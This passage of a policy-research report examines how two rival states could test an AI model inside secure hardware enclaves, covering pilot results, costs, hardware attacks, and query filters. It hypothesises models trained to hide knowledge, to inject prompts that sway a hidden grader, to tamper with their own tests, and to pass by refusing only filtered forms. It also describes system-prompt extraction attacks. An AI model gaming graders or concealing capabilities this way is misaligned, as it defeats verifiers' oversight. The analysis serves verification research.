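State A could abuse the result in a similar way. Its hidden grading code has to process the model's answers, so it could encode other facts about them in the digits of a score. A count of refusals out of 2,000 has 2,001 possible values and so carries less than 11 bits, but a score with 15 decimal places could carry about 50. Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's allow-list should also exclude operations that leak the developer's secrets. That rule is harder to define than a ban on network access, because almost any calculation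 on the answers could help encode something. Agreeing on the exact form of the result is a simpler safeguard.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, first tried the procedure in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that used only public material, so neither side risked exposing secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a collection of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and one NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip (GPU) with enclave support.

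A researcher wrote the test code using fake versions of the model and the questions. Both organisations then approved and signed all the code without seeing each other's data. This version of the procedure had no redactions, so Anthropic could read the test code and the researcher could see the model's full architecture. Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestations. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, anyone could run such a checking service, but its users have to trust whoever runs it.

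Proposing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 per cent. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* gives the running time only as "under two hours". The participants found that the process exposed them to too much technical detail, and they asked for something like the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure connection.

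The trial showed that a government body and an AI company could agree on a computation and have an enclave enforce the agreement. It couldn't show whether either would trust the enclave with a real secret, and OpenMined later said that it had missed this central milestone. The five questions also took nearly 27 minutes of human work, which is a lot, but most of that work would not grow with the number of questions. State A would need approval only once, for its whole program, rather than for each of its 2,000 probes.

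### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype without an outside partner. The prototype adds a public log of what the enclave tested. After running a test, the enclave signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, and this statement goes into the log.

When people later use the model, it runs in an enclave again, which checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log and signs each answer. A user can therefore confirm that the answer came from the model that received the score. State A could use the same method to check that State B's public service runs the model that passed, but it would learn nothing about a second copy that State B ran elsewhere without an enclave.

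The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which at the time had no GPUs, so the model ran on CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to 4 bits per weight so that it would fit, and tested it with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. They put the cost at 2.2 times that of ordinary CPU inference. This figure is not a slowdown, and the table shows where it comes from.

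| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The 2.2 is the ratio between the prices per token, $5.80 with the enclave and $2.61 without it. The enclave made the model only about 10 per cent slower. The rest of the increase came from renting a larger machine, at twice the price, to get the same number of cores for the model. Inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as inference on a GPU. The researchers' figure of 21.7 times is for the processor without an enclave.

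If each of State A's 2,000 probes produced a 500-token answer, the answers would total a million tokens. The prototype would take a little over six days to generate them, at a cost of $58, while the GPU would take less than an hour and a half and cost $1.20. The difference in price would be negligible for a state, but the delay might matter. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with GPU enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, but later measurements have been far lower.

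Compression may be a more serious problem for a verdict. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model on the GPU scored 58.9 per cent. Toxic answers were about equally common, at 2.4 and 2.6 per cent. If State B submitted a compressed copy, State A might conclude that the real model was less capable than it is. The prototype can prove that one model is a compressed version of another, but not that the two behave alike.

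Schnabl and colleagues also considered what to do if the parties don't trust the same manufacturer. The parties could repeat the test in enclaves from several manufacturers, and each could rely on whichever attestation it trusted. This makes the score more credible but the secrets less safe, because a break in any one enclave would be enough to leak the weights and the questions.

### The 2026 double-blind pilot

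In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues complained that existing ways of testing proprietary models did too little to protect the evaluator's privacy. As far as its participants know, the pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 was the first to use an enclave to protect real secrets on both sides. Isaac and colleagues compare the purpose to keeping an exam paper from a student until the exam begins.

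Two evaluators took part. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which included requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set of prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

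Both trials tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on Google's cloud, in an enclave with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. Google sent the model's weights into the enclave, and the evaluators sent their prompts. OpenMined reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

The general design for such tests sends only summary scores to the evaluator. In the AILuminate test, however, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them by hand. The enclave therefore protected Google's weights and code, but not whatever the answers revealed about the model. This posed little risk to Google, which already sold access to the model. But if State A tested State B's model in this way, it would still receive the information accidentally leaked in 2,000 full answers.

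The published account describes the set-up but gives no scores. It is mainly useful for showing that the procedure works with real secrets. Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the protection.

- **Some of Google's code stayed hidden and unchecked.** Google's software for running the model includes proprietary operations that don't appear in open libraries. Replacing them would have been too much work for the pilot, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code or confirm that it kept to an allow-list. Google's side told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
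- **Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system.** Google publishes its source code and the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the process that builds it. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody without the keys can produce an identical copy.
- **Google vouched for the enclave.** The evaluators relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

These gaps reinforce each other. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company can cheat only with the manufacturer's help. In this pilot, Google ran the cloud, owned the model, supplied the operating system and checked the attestation. A dishonest Google could, in principle, have vouched for an enclave running something else. The 2024 trial separated these roles better, since neither Microsoft nor NVIDIA owned the model or the questions, but that trial had no secrets to protect.

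The pilot therefore gives good evidence that an enclave can prevent accidents, such as test prompts ending up in training data because a server logged them. Preventing accidents was one of the pilot's main aims. It gives much weaker evidence that an enclave can stop a developer who is determined to read the prompts.

The hardware doesn't seem to require Google's role in the attestation. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype on the same types of chip, an Intel processor and an H100, that lets users verify the processor and the GPU separately. The prototype also keeps a tamper-proof log of the software. It was designed to serve a model privately to its users, and was tested with a small open model, Llama-3 8B. Someone would still have to adapt it to a test with two sets of secrets.

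Trask and colleagues also speculate that attestation could help with models that interfere with their own tests. They suggest that if a model tried to change its weights or the software around it, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the test would halt. That seems doubtful because, by their own description, the chip measures the software as it loads, and an administrator who logged in later could change it unnoticed. The enclave would have to keep measuring the software while the model ran to detect such tampering.

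As in 2024, the human work took longer than the computing. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind tests more than computing does. The organisations involved were friendly and shared an interest in success. Two rival states would presumably argue for longer over every redacted line.

### What the protection costs

*Double Blind Evals* puts the loss of computing speed at less than 5 per cent. That figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post, and the pilot did not measure it. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found a broadly similar loss of less than 7 per cent for typical language model use on chips of the H100's generation, and almost none for large models or long texts.

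NVIDIA claims minimal losses for Blackwell, the next generation. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) checked this by running the same work on one machine with the protection on and off. They measured a loss in the low single digits when the software was set up correctly.

The evidence is thinner for models that need several GPUs. When Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, searched for earlier public measurements in June 2026, it found only one paper on several Hopper chips working together, and that paper had used emulated drivers. Large models need several GPUs because they don't fit in the memory of one. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes, and the single H100 in Google's pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory.

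The GPU itself runs at almost full speed inside an enclave. Most of the slowdown comes from the link between the GPU and the main processor, because the machine has to encrypt everything that crosses it. Software that rarely uses the link slows down only a little, but the slowdown is much larger with constant use. Phala, a company in the same business as Tinfoil, gives an example from vLLM, a common program for running language models. One of vLLM's default settings normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step by overlapping two tasks. Inside an enclave the tasks can't overlap, and the setting adds about 4 milliseconds per step.

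### Reading the model's internals

State A may not learn what it needs to know from the model's answers alone. If State B has trained its model to hide what it knows about power grids, the model may fail every question about them even though the knowledge remains in its weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators have to study a model's internals to find such hidden risks. They would look, for example, at its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while producing an answer.

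*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows closer scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can enable that access. It also notes that practice lags behind what is possible. Brundage and colleagues likewise found that outsiders' access to internals was "highly limited" at the start of 2026.

An enclave could let State A study the model's internals without taking the weights away, but with a greater loss of speed. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried this on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight NVIDIA H200 chips. It read the activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave slowed the work by 33 to 38 per cent. They work for Tinfoil,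 which supplied the enclaves and has an interest in showing that the method is practical.

Their breakdown gives 33.4 per cent for GLM-5.1. The 38 per cent comes from a second set of timings, for a model they don't name.

| How the model ran | Without the enclave | With the enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| With a standard shortcut turned off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
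| With the shortcut off and vllm-lens reading activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The shortcut explains most of the difference. Normally, vLLM records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token, and the GPU replays the whole recording on a single command. vllm-lens can't copy activations out during a replay, so the processor has to send each instruction separately across the encrypted link. Reading the activations adds only a few more percentage points. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the shortcut for the layers that the evaluator isn't reading, but they haven't built this yet.

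The percentages understate how much slower such a test would be, because each one compares times with and without an enclave within a single row. Turning off the shortcut makes the model about three and a half times slower even without an enclave. If the times in all three rows are for the same task, a verifier who reads activations inside an enclave waits almost five times as long as someone who runs the model normally outside one. State A could probably accept that delay for 2,000 probes.

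State B would worry more about what leaves the enclave. Suppose its model has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and stores each activation in 16 bits. The activations at one layer for one token then take 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times the 17-bit ceiling for the token itself. A single exported list of activations would also reveal the hidden dimension, because State A could count the numbers in it, whereas working it out from token probabilities takes about 4,100 lists of probabilities.

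*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes limiting this leak with two barriers between the evaluator and the model inside the enclave. One is a standard interface that lets the evaluator analyze the model's internals without seeing the raw weights. The other is a controlled export stage that limits how much of the results can leave the enclave. For example, State A might run a classifier on the activations to detect whether the model is withholding knowledge, and export only a yes or no for each answer, or at most 2,000 bits in all.

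According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, Pour Demain's design also offers limited access to a model's internals. An evaluator could record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, and trace which parts of the model handle a given input. Altering activations gives a verifier more power than reading them, because it can cause behaviour that no probe would. State B might object that a failure found this way could never happen in normal use.

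The proposal includes a formal threat analysis and three ways to divide trust between the parties, intended to persuade as many developers as possible to take part. It rates the underlying enclave technology as ready for production. The layer that would read the internals and control the exports is still an unvalidated design. Pour Demain's run showed that existing tools can read a very large model inside an enclave at a tolerable speed, which supports part of the proposal. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that the run also demonstrated rules for access, but they report no attempt to get around those rules. Someone would have to try before State B could rely on them, and the small pilot facility that the proposal recommends would be a sensible place to do so.

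## Would an enclave hold for adaptive probing between distrustful states?

Even a perfect enclave would not settle what State A may learn from the answers. In the 2026 pilot, for example, AVERI's staff read the model's answers in full. Adaptive probing makes this harder to avoid, because someone or something has to read each answer before writing the next probe. The two states can put that reader outside the enclave or inside it. They also have to ask whether the enclave would hold against a government that has the machine in its own building.

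### If the testers stay outside

State A's testers could work from their own offices. They would send encrypted probes into the enclave, receive encrypted answers and decide what to try next, perhaps using an attacker model on State A's computers. The enclave would contain only State B's model, so the test would need little more computing power than ordinary use of that model.

State B could still watch the traffic even though it couldn't read the probes. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that the timing and volume of requests can reveal sensitive information even when their contents are encrypted. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.) For example, if 40 short probes follow one unusually long answer, State B can guess that the answer interested the testers.

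State A would learn far more, because it would receive all 2,000 answers in full.

State A can catch a faulty grader by having its staff reread some of the answers and compare scores, but State B can't because the grader runs on State A's computers. If State A announces that the model complied with 300 harmful requests, State B can't tell whether the count is accurate, a grader error or a lie. To settle such disputes, the enclave could sign a hash of every probe and answer during the session. State A could then reveal a few disputed exchanges and prove that the model gave those answers, but State B would see the probes in those exchanges.

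### If the attacker model goes inside

State A could instead send its attacker model, with its instructions and grader, into the enclave alongside State B's model. The programs would run the whole session without human involvement, and only the verdict would leave the enclave. A verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive carries at most 1.6 bits, compared with up to 17 million bits for 2,000 full answers.

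The enclave trials haven't tested this design. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a related design, Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model inside an enclave reads one party's private files and returns "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". That limits each answer to two bits, but the model only reads files and doesn't attack another model. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of an AI system that both states trust to run evaluations. They think it could check complex properties without revealing anything else, if AI technology develops favourably.

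The two states would have to fix the time of the verdict as well as its form. If State A's program could finish at any second within an hour, its finishing time could carry almost 12 bits of information about State B's model, several times as much as the verdict itself. The enclave could prevent this by holding every verdict until an agreed time.

The sealed design also needs more computing power. If the tested model, the attacker model and the grader each have 100 billion 16-bit weights, they take up a total of 600 gigabytes. They would need at least eight GPUs of the size used in Google's pilot, not counting working memory. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips suit this set-up because they encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Trask and colleagues name clusters of protected GPUs as their next step. State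 A could save a third of the memory by using one model as both attacker and grader, but a model that overlooked a kind of harm when attacking would probably miss it when grading too.

The sealed design, with everything inside the enclave, leaks the least when the enclave works, but it also gives State A the most to lose if the enclave fails. A break would expose State A's attacker model and everything else State A sent in, and State B could then generate as many of State A's attacks as it liked. With the testers outside, a break would expose 2,000 probes instead.

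### Checking a grader that nobody can see

A sealed grader can give a wrong verdict without anyone noticing, because the two states would see only an ordinary verdict. State A might have rigged the grader to fail whatever State B submits. State B might have trained its model to include sentences in its answers that persuade the grader to lower the score. This is a form of prompt injection, and Cankaya notes that the Agentic Witnessing paper names prompt injection as a risk. The attacker model might also refuse to write attacks, which would let a dangerous model pass.

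Testing control models would catch the cruder failures. Before the real session, the same sealed programs could test a public model without safeguards, which should fail, and another that refuses everything, which should pass. The enclave would have to hide which model was under test, since a rigged grader could otherwise grade the controls correctly and cheat only in the real session. Even then, the grader might recognise State B's model by its style. Each control also uses as much computing power as a full session.

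The states could also recheck a random sample of the grader's scores. If the grader misjudges a share $p$ of the answers, checking $n$ of them finds at least one mistake with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

At an error rate of 1 per cent, 100 checks have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, and 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance. Cankaya calculates these figures for audits of data-centre records, but the same formula applies to grades. At that rate, 20 of 2,000 scores would be wrong. If the agreement lets a model comply with at most 40 probes, those 20 errors could easily turn a fail into a pass.

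If people did the rechecking, they would read 300 probes and answers, which would undo part of the sealing. State B could instead supply a second grader, also inside the enclave, and the enclave could release only the number of disagreements, which reveals less than 9 bits. But State B has a motive to build a grader that labels every answer harmless, so a large number of disagreements would not show which grader was wrong. A third party might then have to read the disputed answers.

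### What an interrupted session should count as

Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, but how useful that is depends on what the host knows. If State A hosts the enclave and its testers read the answers, State A can stop a session that is heading for a pass. In the sealed design neither state knows the score, so the host wouldn't know whether it was preventing a pass or a fail, unless it could follow the test's progress through a side channel.

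Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest two ways to treat a state that won't cooperate with verification. The other side could presume that the state has broken the agreement's main rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The presumption seems too harsh for a single power cut. Cankaya points out that it isn't obvious whether a technical fault is an accident or sabotage. The threat of detection won't deter states if they can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every malfunction as cheating.

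He proposes a budget for faults, partly because a deliberate fault can carry information. If a program crashes when it finds a certain skill in State B's model, State A learns one bit from the crash, whatever the verdict would have been. Suppose rehearsals show that accidental faults stop 2 per cent of sessions. The chance of three accidental stoppages in ten sessions would then be less than one in a thousand, so the agreement could allow two and investigate the third.

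An interrupted session should produce no verdict, and the model should stay unapproved until a full session succeeds. State B would then gain nothing by stopping a test. State A could still block approval by stopping every session it hosted, so stoppages beyond the budget should count as a breach by the host.

### Why a state might not trust the enclave

An enclave protects its users only if the chip's manufacturer and the machine's operator don't work together against them. If the manufacturer is based in State A and the machine is in State B, State A has to fear the operator, and State B the manufacturer.

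Whoever controls the manufacturer's keys can forge an attestation. State A's government could order the manufacturer to certify an ordinary computer as an enclave, and State B would then send its weights to a machine that State A can read. Gloria Z thinks states probably couldn't accept relying only on manufacturers based in one country.

State A has to worry about the operator, who can open the machine. In 2025, KU Leuven announced that its researchers, with colleagues in Birmingham, had used an attack they called Battering RAM to extract sensitive data from protected servers. The attack used a module that cost less than 50 euros to build.

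In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended physical attacks of this kind to newer memory. Their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for a similar set-up. They extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them certify any computer as a genuine Intel enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU work without any protection. If State B could do the same, it could collect State A's attacker model and return any verdict it liked.

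*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way server processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled text, so an observer can recognise repeats. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that the newer design was meant to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, and a large language model needs that much room. The Hacker News reports another physical attack, DDRop, which works because server processors don't check that the data they read from memory is current. It requires control of the server's software, brief access to the machine and a device costing under $200.

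Intel repeats in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't repair the encryption in current chips.

This position makes sense for the usual customer, a company renting a server in someone else's data centre. *TEE Anchor* notes that tight security at a data centre makes physical attacks harder, because the attacker has to attach a device to the machine. But if State B runs the data centre, it also controls the guards, so they don't protect State A from State B.

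Other attacks need only software. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026), an announcement from a German security research centre, describes a flaw that lets an attacker interfere with enclaves on five generations of AMD processors without reading their memory. In a test between states, this might change a verdict. AMD rated the flaw as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server chips had been available since July 2025. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a more serious failure, in which researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their attestation keys.

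Side channels can also expose the conversation itself. *SparSEEty* (2026) recovered system prompts, users' prompts and a model's answers by watching how programs inside an enclave used memory. The attack worked on programs that run on the main processor and save time by skipping parts of the model. The researchers leave open whether other protected systems leak in the same way. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) finds that nobody has systematically studied such leaks from language models in enclaves. If they are common, an operator in State B could read State A's probes during the session, and an operator in State A could read State B's system prompt.

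Manufacturers treat many side channels, like physical attacks, as outside their responsibility. AMD's *TDXRay*, a notice about a tool that traces memory use in Intel's enclaves, classes the techniques as known and outside the scope of AMD's protection. It advises programmers to write software that doesn't reveal secrets through such traces. State A could check its own code for such leaks, but it would also have to rely on State B's code for running the tested model, since that code handles the probes.

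Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Battering RAM and *TEE.fail* support that judgement, since university researchers carried out both attacks with cheap equipment and a state could spend far more. However, manufacturers can design future chips to resist the attacks that researchers publish.

Gloria Z is more optimistic. She thinks the many security problems can be fixed, given years of attempts to break the hardware and more openness from its makers. Companies that sell private AI services have commercial reasons to pay for some of this work, though she concedes that they gain little from defending against a hostile state. She sees no settled answer to the problem of the manufacturer's keys. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) argues that enclaves are currently the only practical way to protect a language model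 while it runs, but it considers companies that use the cloud. Those companies can rely on guards and contracts that two rival states don't share.

### Relying on something other than the chip

Verification researchers have proposed several ways to depend less on the chip and its manufacturer. Most require physical access to the machine, which Scher and Thiergart argue can often substitute for missing technology.

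| Arrangement | Main cost | What each side must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Standard machine that both sides inspect and guard | Inspectors and permanent guards | Its own inspectors, and still the chip maker |
| Jointly designed chips | Years of development and new hardware | The shared design and the factory |
| Guarded neutral site | A secure building, and secrets that leave home | The host country, besides the inspectors and chip maker |
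| Different machines that check one another | At least three times the computing power | Its own machine, and the walls and cables around all of them |
| Memory wiping after the test | From tens of minutes to several hours | That the machine has no undeclared storage |
| Trusted third party | Little extra computing power | The third party's honesty and security |

Joint inspection works better against added devices than against altered chips. Inspectors from both states could look inside the machine before a session and guard it until the end, which would make physical attacks like those of 2025 much harder. Cankaya adds that a state usually wants to hide its cheating, so even a small chance of discovery may deter it. But he admits that a state could practise in secret on an identical machine until its attack worked reliably.

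A manufacturer could also sabotage the chips in the factory. Cankaya cites research on altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This adds no circuits and is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

**Jointly designed chips** would address the source of that problem. Baker and colleagues call for thoroughly vetted open designs and a way to check finished chips against them by scanning, but list both as unsolved research problems. Cankaya would rather not wait for such chips. He says that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips, which are far less complicated than a GPU.

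Scher and Thiergart describe a smaller step, in which a separate secure processor sits beside an ordinary AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. The states would still have to trust the added processor, which is simpler than a GPU but would hold the keys for the whole test.

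**A neutral site** would mean that neither state holds the machine. Baker and colleagues say that small clusters of computers that both sides can physically secure still need to be built. The test wouldn't need a large building, since Cankaya suggests that the equipment for checking evidence might fit into three server racks. But State B's weights would have to leave its territory, and the host country's intelligence service might want them too. For his own system, Cankaya would prefer to put the equipment inside the developer's facility, so that sensitive data doesn't leave even in encrypted form. State A would then have to send its attacks to State B.

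Using machines with different hardware and software reduces the need to trust any one chip. In Cankaya's design, State A, State B and a third party each supply one machine, and the machines sit in a sealed, guarded room without a network connection. This design could be adapted to State A's test.

1. Optical splitters, which are simple pieces of fused glass, send every input to all three machines.
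2. Each machine carries out the test and produces a verdict.
3. If the three verdicts agree, one copy goes to each state. If they differ, nothing leaves the room and the states investigate.

State A's machine might contain a program that copies State B's weights, but it could not send them out unseen. Its only output passes through State B's equipment, which compares the output with its own result and removes any hidden signal in the timing or the light. Glass fibres and walls are far easier to inspect than a processor.

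Adaptive probing is harder for this design than a fixed list of probes. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change a word in the answer to, say, probe 40. The attacker model may then write a different probe 41, and the three machines would no longer be running the same test. Cankaya addresses this by recording the details that affect rounding, such as chip type, software versions and the number of requests the chip processed together, so that other machines can reproduce the calculation exactly. He has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with software he hasn't yet made efficient. The replay would also have to cover the attacker model and the grader, since a rounding difference in either could change the rest of the session.

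Cankaya designed the system to check how a developer uses its computers, so the most sensitive data in it belongs to the developer. In State A's test, the attacks are secret too. State B's machine would still contain a copy of them at the end, so State B couldn't be allowed to take it home.

One answer is **memory wiping**, in which State A fills the machine's entire memory with random data that can't be compressed, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen places. If State B's machine had kept the attacks, it wouldn't have room for all the random data and would give some wrong answers. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. Experiments are at an early stage, and he lists hidden spare capacity in storage chips as an open problem. For equipment that fits into three racks, the states could destroy the drives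 instead.

**A trusted third party** could replace much of this setup by running the whole test itself. But it would then hold both sides' secrets, and a single spy on its staff could steal them all. It would probably also have to buy its chips from the same few manufacturers. If the third party instead ran one of three machines that must all agree, both sides would need to trust it much less, because it could block a verdict but couldn't produce a false one alone.

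Cankaya's fallback is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that would let State B prove that its model gave a certain answer without revealing the weights. One system needed 803 seconds on a single GPU to produce such a proof for 2,048 tokens from a model with 13 billion parameters. If each probe and its answer totaled 600 tokens, proving all 2,000 exchanges would take about five and a half days at that rate. But State B would have to run the model itself to produce the proof, so it would see every attack State A used in its probes.

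For now, the easiest arrangement to build is probably an ordinary enclave on a machine that both states have inspected, in a room that both guard. The manufacturer's keys would remain a weakness, but a smaller one. Chuang and colleagues report that some enclave users are starting to accept only specific processors that they know to be in secure places. The two states could go further and carry their encrypted secrets to the inspected machine by hand, so that a forged attestation from a computer elsewhere would gain the forger nothing.

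## Can filters on queries and answers keep the probing within scope?

An enclave can hide the probes and the weights while a test runs, but it doesn't limit what the results reveal. Tlaie and Farrell list these two problems separately, as input privacy and output privacy. The states could add four controls to keep the results within the agreed scope, and a probe from State A would pass through them in this order.

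1. A query filter compares the probe with the agreed scope and blocks it if it falls outside.
2. A query budget deducts the probe from State A's allowance and ends the session when the allowance runs out.
3. An answer filter removes or withholds out-of-scope material in the model's answer.
4. An output limit restricts what leaves the test environment, for example to a short report in a format fixed beforehand.

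### Who runs each control?

If State B runs the query filter, as a company would for its own customers, it needs the probes in plain text. It could then collect all 2,000, and the enclave would protect nothing for State A. If State A runs the filter on its own computers, the probes stay secret, but State B can't tell whether the filter is even switched on. The remaining option is a filter that both states have agreed on and that runs inside the enclave, where neither can read the probes it checks.

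Both states would have to read the filter's code. Otherwise State B might add a rule that blocks whatever its model handles badly, or State A might add an exception that lets its own out-of-scope probes through. The rules can also leak information. If State B insists on blocking questions about one cipher, State A will wonder what the model can do with that cipher. State B would be safer asking for a broad rule, such as one that covers all of cryptography.

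The answer filter has to run in the same place, because an answer usually reveals what the question was. But State B can enforce the budget itself, because it can count encrypted messages without reading them.

The states need to set filter rules for each agreement rather than ban certain techniques outright, because a technique that is overreach in one test may be the purpose of another. Tlaie and Farrell include membership inference among the methods of a legitimate evaluator, who may need to know whether a model leaks private training data. The same probes would be out of scope in a test about power grids.

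### What AdvGuard detects

No published study has tested a query filter on a verifier's traffic. The closest work is AdvGuard, a program that Nayan and colleagues described in October 2026. It is meant to stop people from extracting a system prompt through a series of queries that each look harmless. It reads only the queries, not the model's answers or the system prompt.

1. A small language model gives each query a risk score from 0 to 1, and AdvGuard blocks queries that score above 0.8.
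2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. Repeated rewordings of one request form a growing cluster. Once a cluster contains 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high.
3. A neural network examines the shape of any unusual cluster. In a chain, each query resembles the one before, while in a star many queries resemble the same one. Both can have the same total similarity, so the shape adds information. If the network classes the cluster as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

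For their main test, Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four published attack methods into harmless traffic, at a ratio of one to nine. AdvGuard caught between 91.1 and 100 per cent of the attack queries and wrongly blocked at most 3.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It also caught an average of 99.98 per cent of queries from attack methods that the researchers had left out of its training. It added about 33 milliseconds per query, or just over a minute for 2,000 probes.

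They then placed AdvGuard between two adaptive attackers and four open models, GPT-2, Falcon3, LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, all much weaker than the models that two states would negotiate over. The attackers obtained the whole system prompt word for word in 74 to 98 per cent of cases without a defence, and in 1 to 9 per cent with AdvGuard. Some of the content may still have leaked. In the worst case, on Qwen 2.5, the recovered text's overlap in wording with the prompt fell from 0.94 to 0.52, although its similarity in meaning fell further, from 0.99 to 0.25.

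AdvGuard made more mistakes when the harmless traffic was varied. In one test, the researchers mixed queries from all four attack methods with real conversations between people and chatbots. AdvGuard still caught 98 per cent of the attack queries, but its scores imply that about a quarter of the queries it blocked were harmless.

AdvGuard may also react too slowly for State B. Its second and third stages need at least 30 related queries, but Zheng and colleagues' agent recovered the gist of system prompts in at most 20 attempts. Only the first stage can help against an attack that short. On its own, that stage caught at least 95 per cent of the attack queries in one set of tests but only 69 per cent in another. At the lower rate, about six of 20 attempts would get through.

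State A's more basic objection is that AdvGuard might end its session after the first few dozen related probes. AdvGuard looks for users who keep rewording a request after each refusal, which is what an attacker model does when it works properly. The network in the third stage receives information about how similar the queries are and how they connect, but not about their subject. It could therefore be unable to distinguish a cluster of rewordings about the system prompt from a cluster about grid controls.

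Nayan and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to detecting people who search for jailbreaks. That would suit a company that wants to keep them out, but State A's verifier is there to find jailbreaks. The states could retrain the network on examples of legitimate adaptive probing. State A's own past sessions would be the best examples, but they would reveal its methods, so the states might have to use sessions from a public tool such as Petri instead. The training would also have to cover other languages, because every prompt in the study was in English.

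### When the filter blocks the wrong probes

Suppose the two states agree on a filter that blocks 5 per cent of legitimate probes and 90 per cent of overreaching ones. State A sends 900 legitimate probes and 100 overreaching ones.

| | Let through | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate probes | 855 | 45 |
| Overreaching probes | 10 | 90 |

These invented rates are close to AdvGuard's worst results in its main test, which would have meant blocking 31 legitimate probes and letting nine overreaching ones through. Neither state would be satisfied, because the ten overreaching probes that got past the filter might be enough to recover the gist of State B's system prompt, and a third of the 135 blocked probes were legitimate.

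The 45 lost probes could also change the verdict. Suppose the agreement tolerates five failures, and State B's model would fail on nine of the 900 legitimate probes. The model should then fail the test, but if all nine are among the 45, State A sees no failures and the model passes.

The filter is unlikely to make its mistakes at random. If it did, the chance of losing all nine would be less than one in a billion, though the chance of losing at least one would be 37 per cent. But probes that get past a model's safeguards are often strangely worded, which also makes them more likely to look like overreach. State B could make this worse on purpose. Since it has read the filter's code, it could train its model to refuse everything except requests in a form that the filter always blocks. The model would pass, and State B could then use it without the filter.

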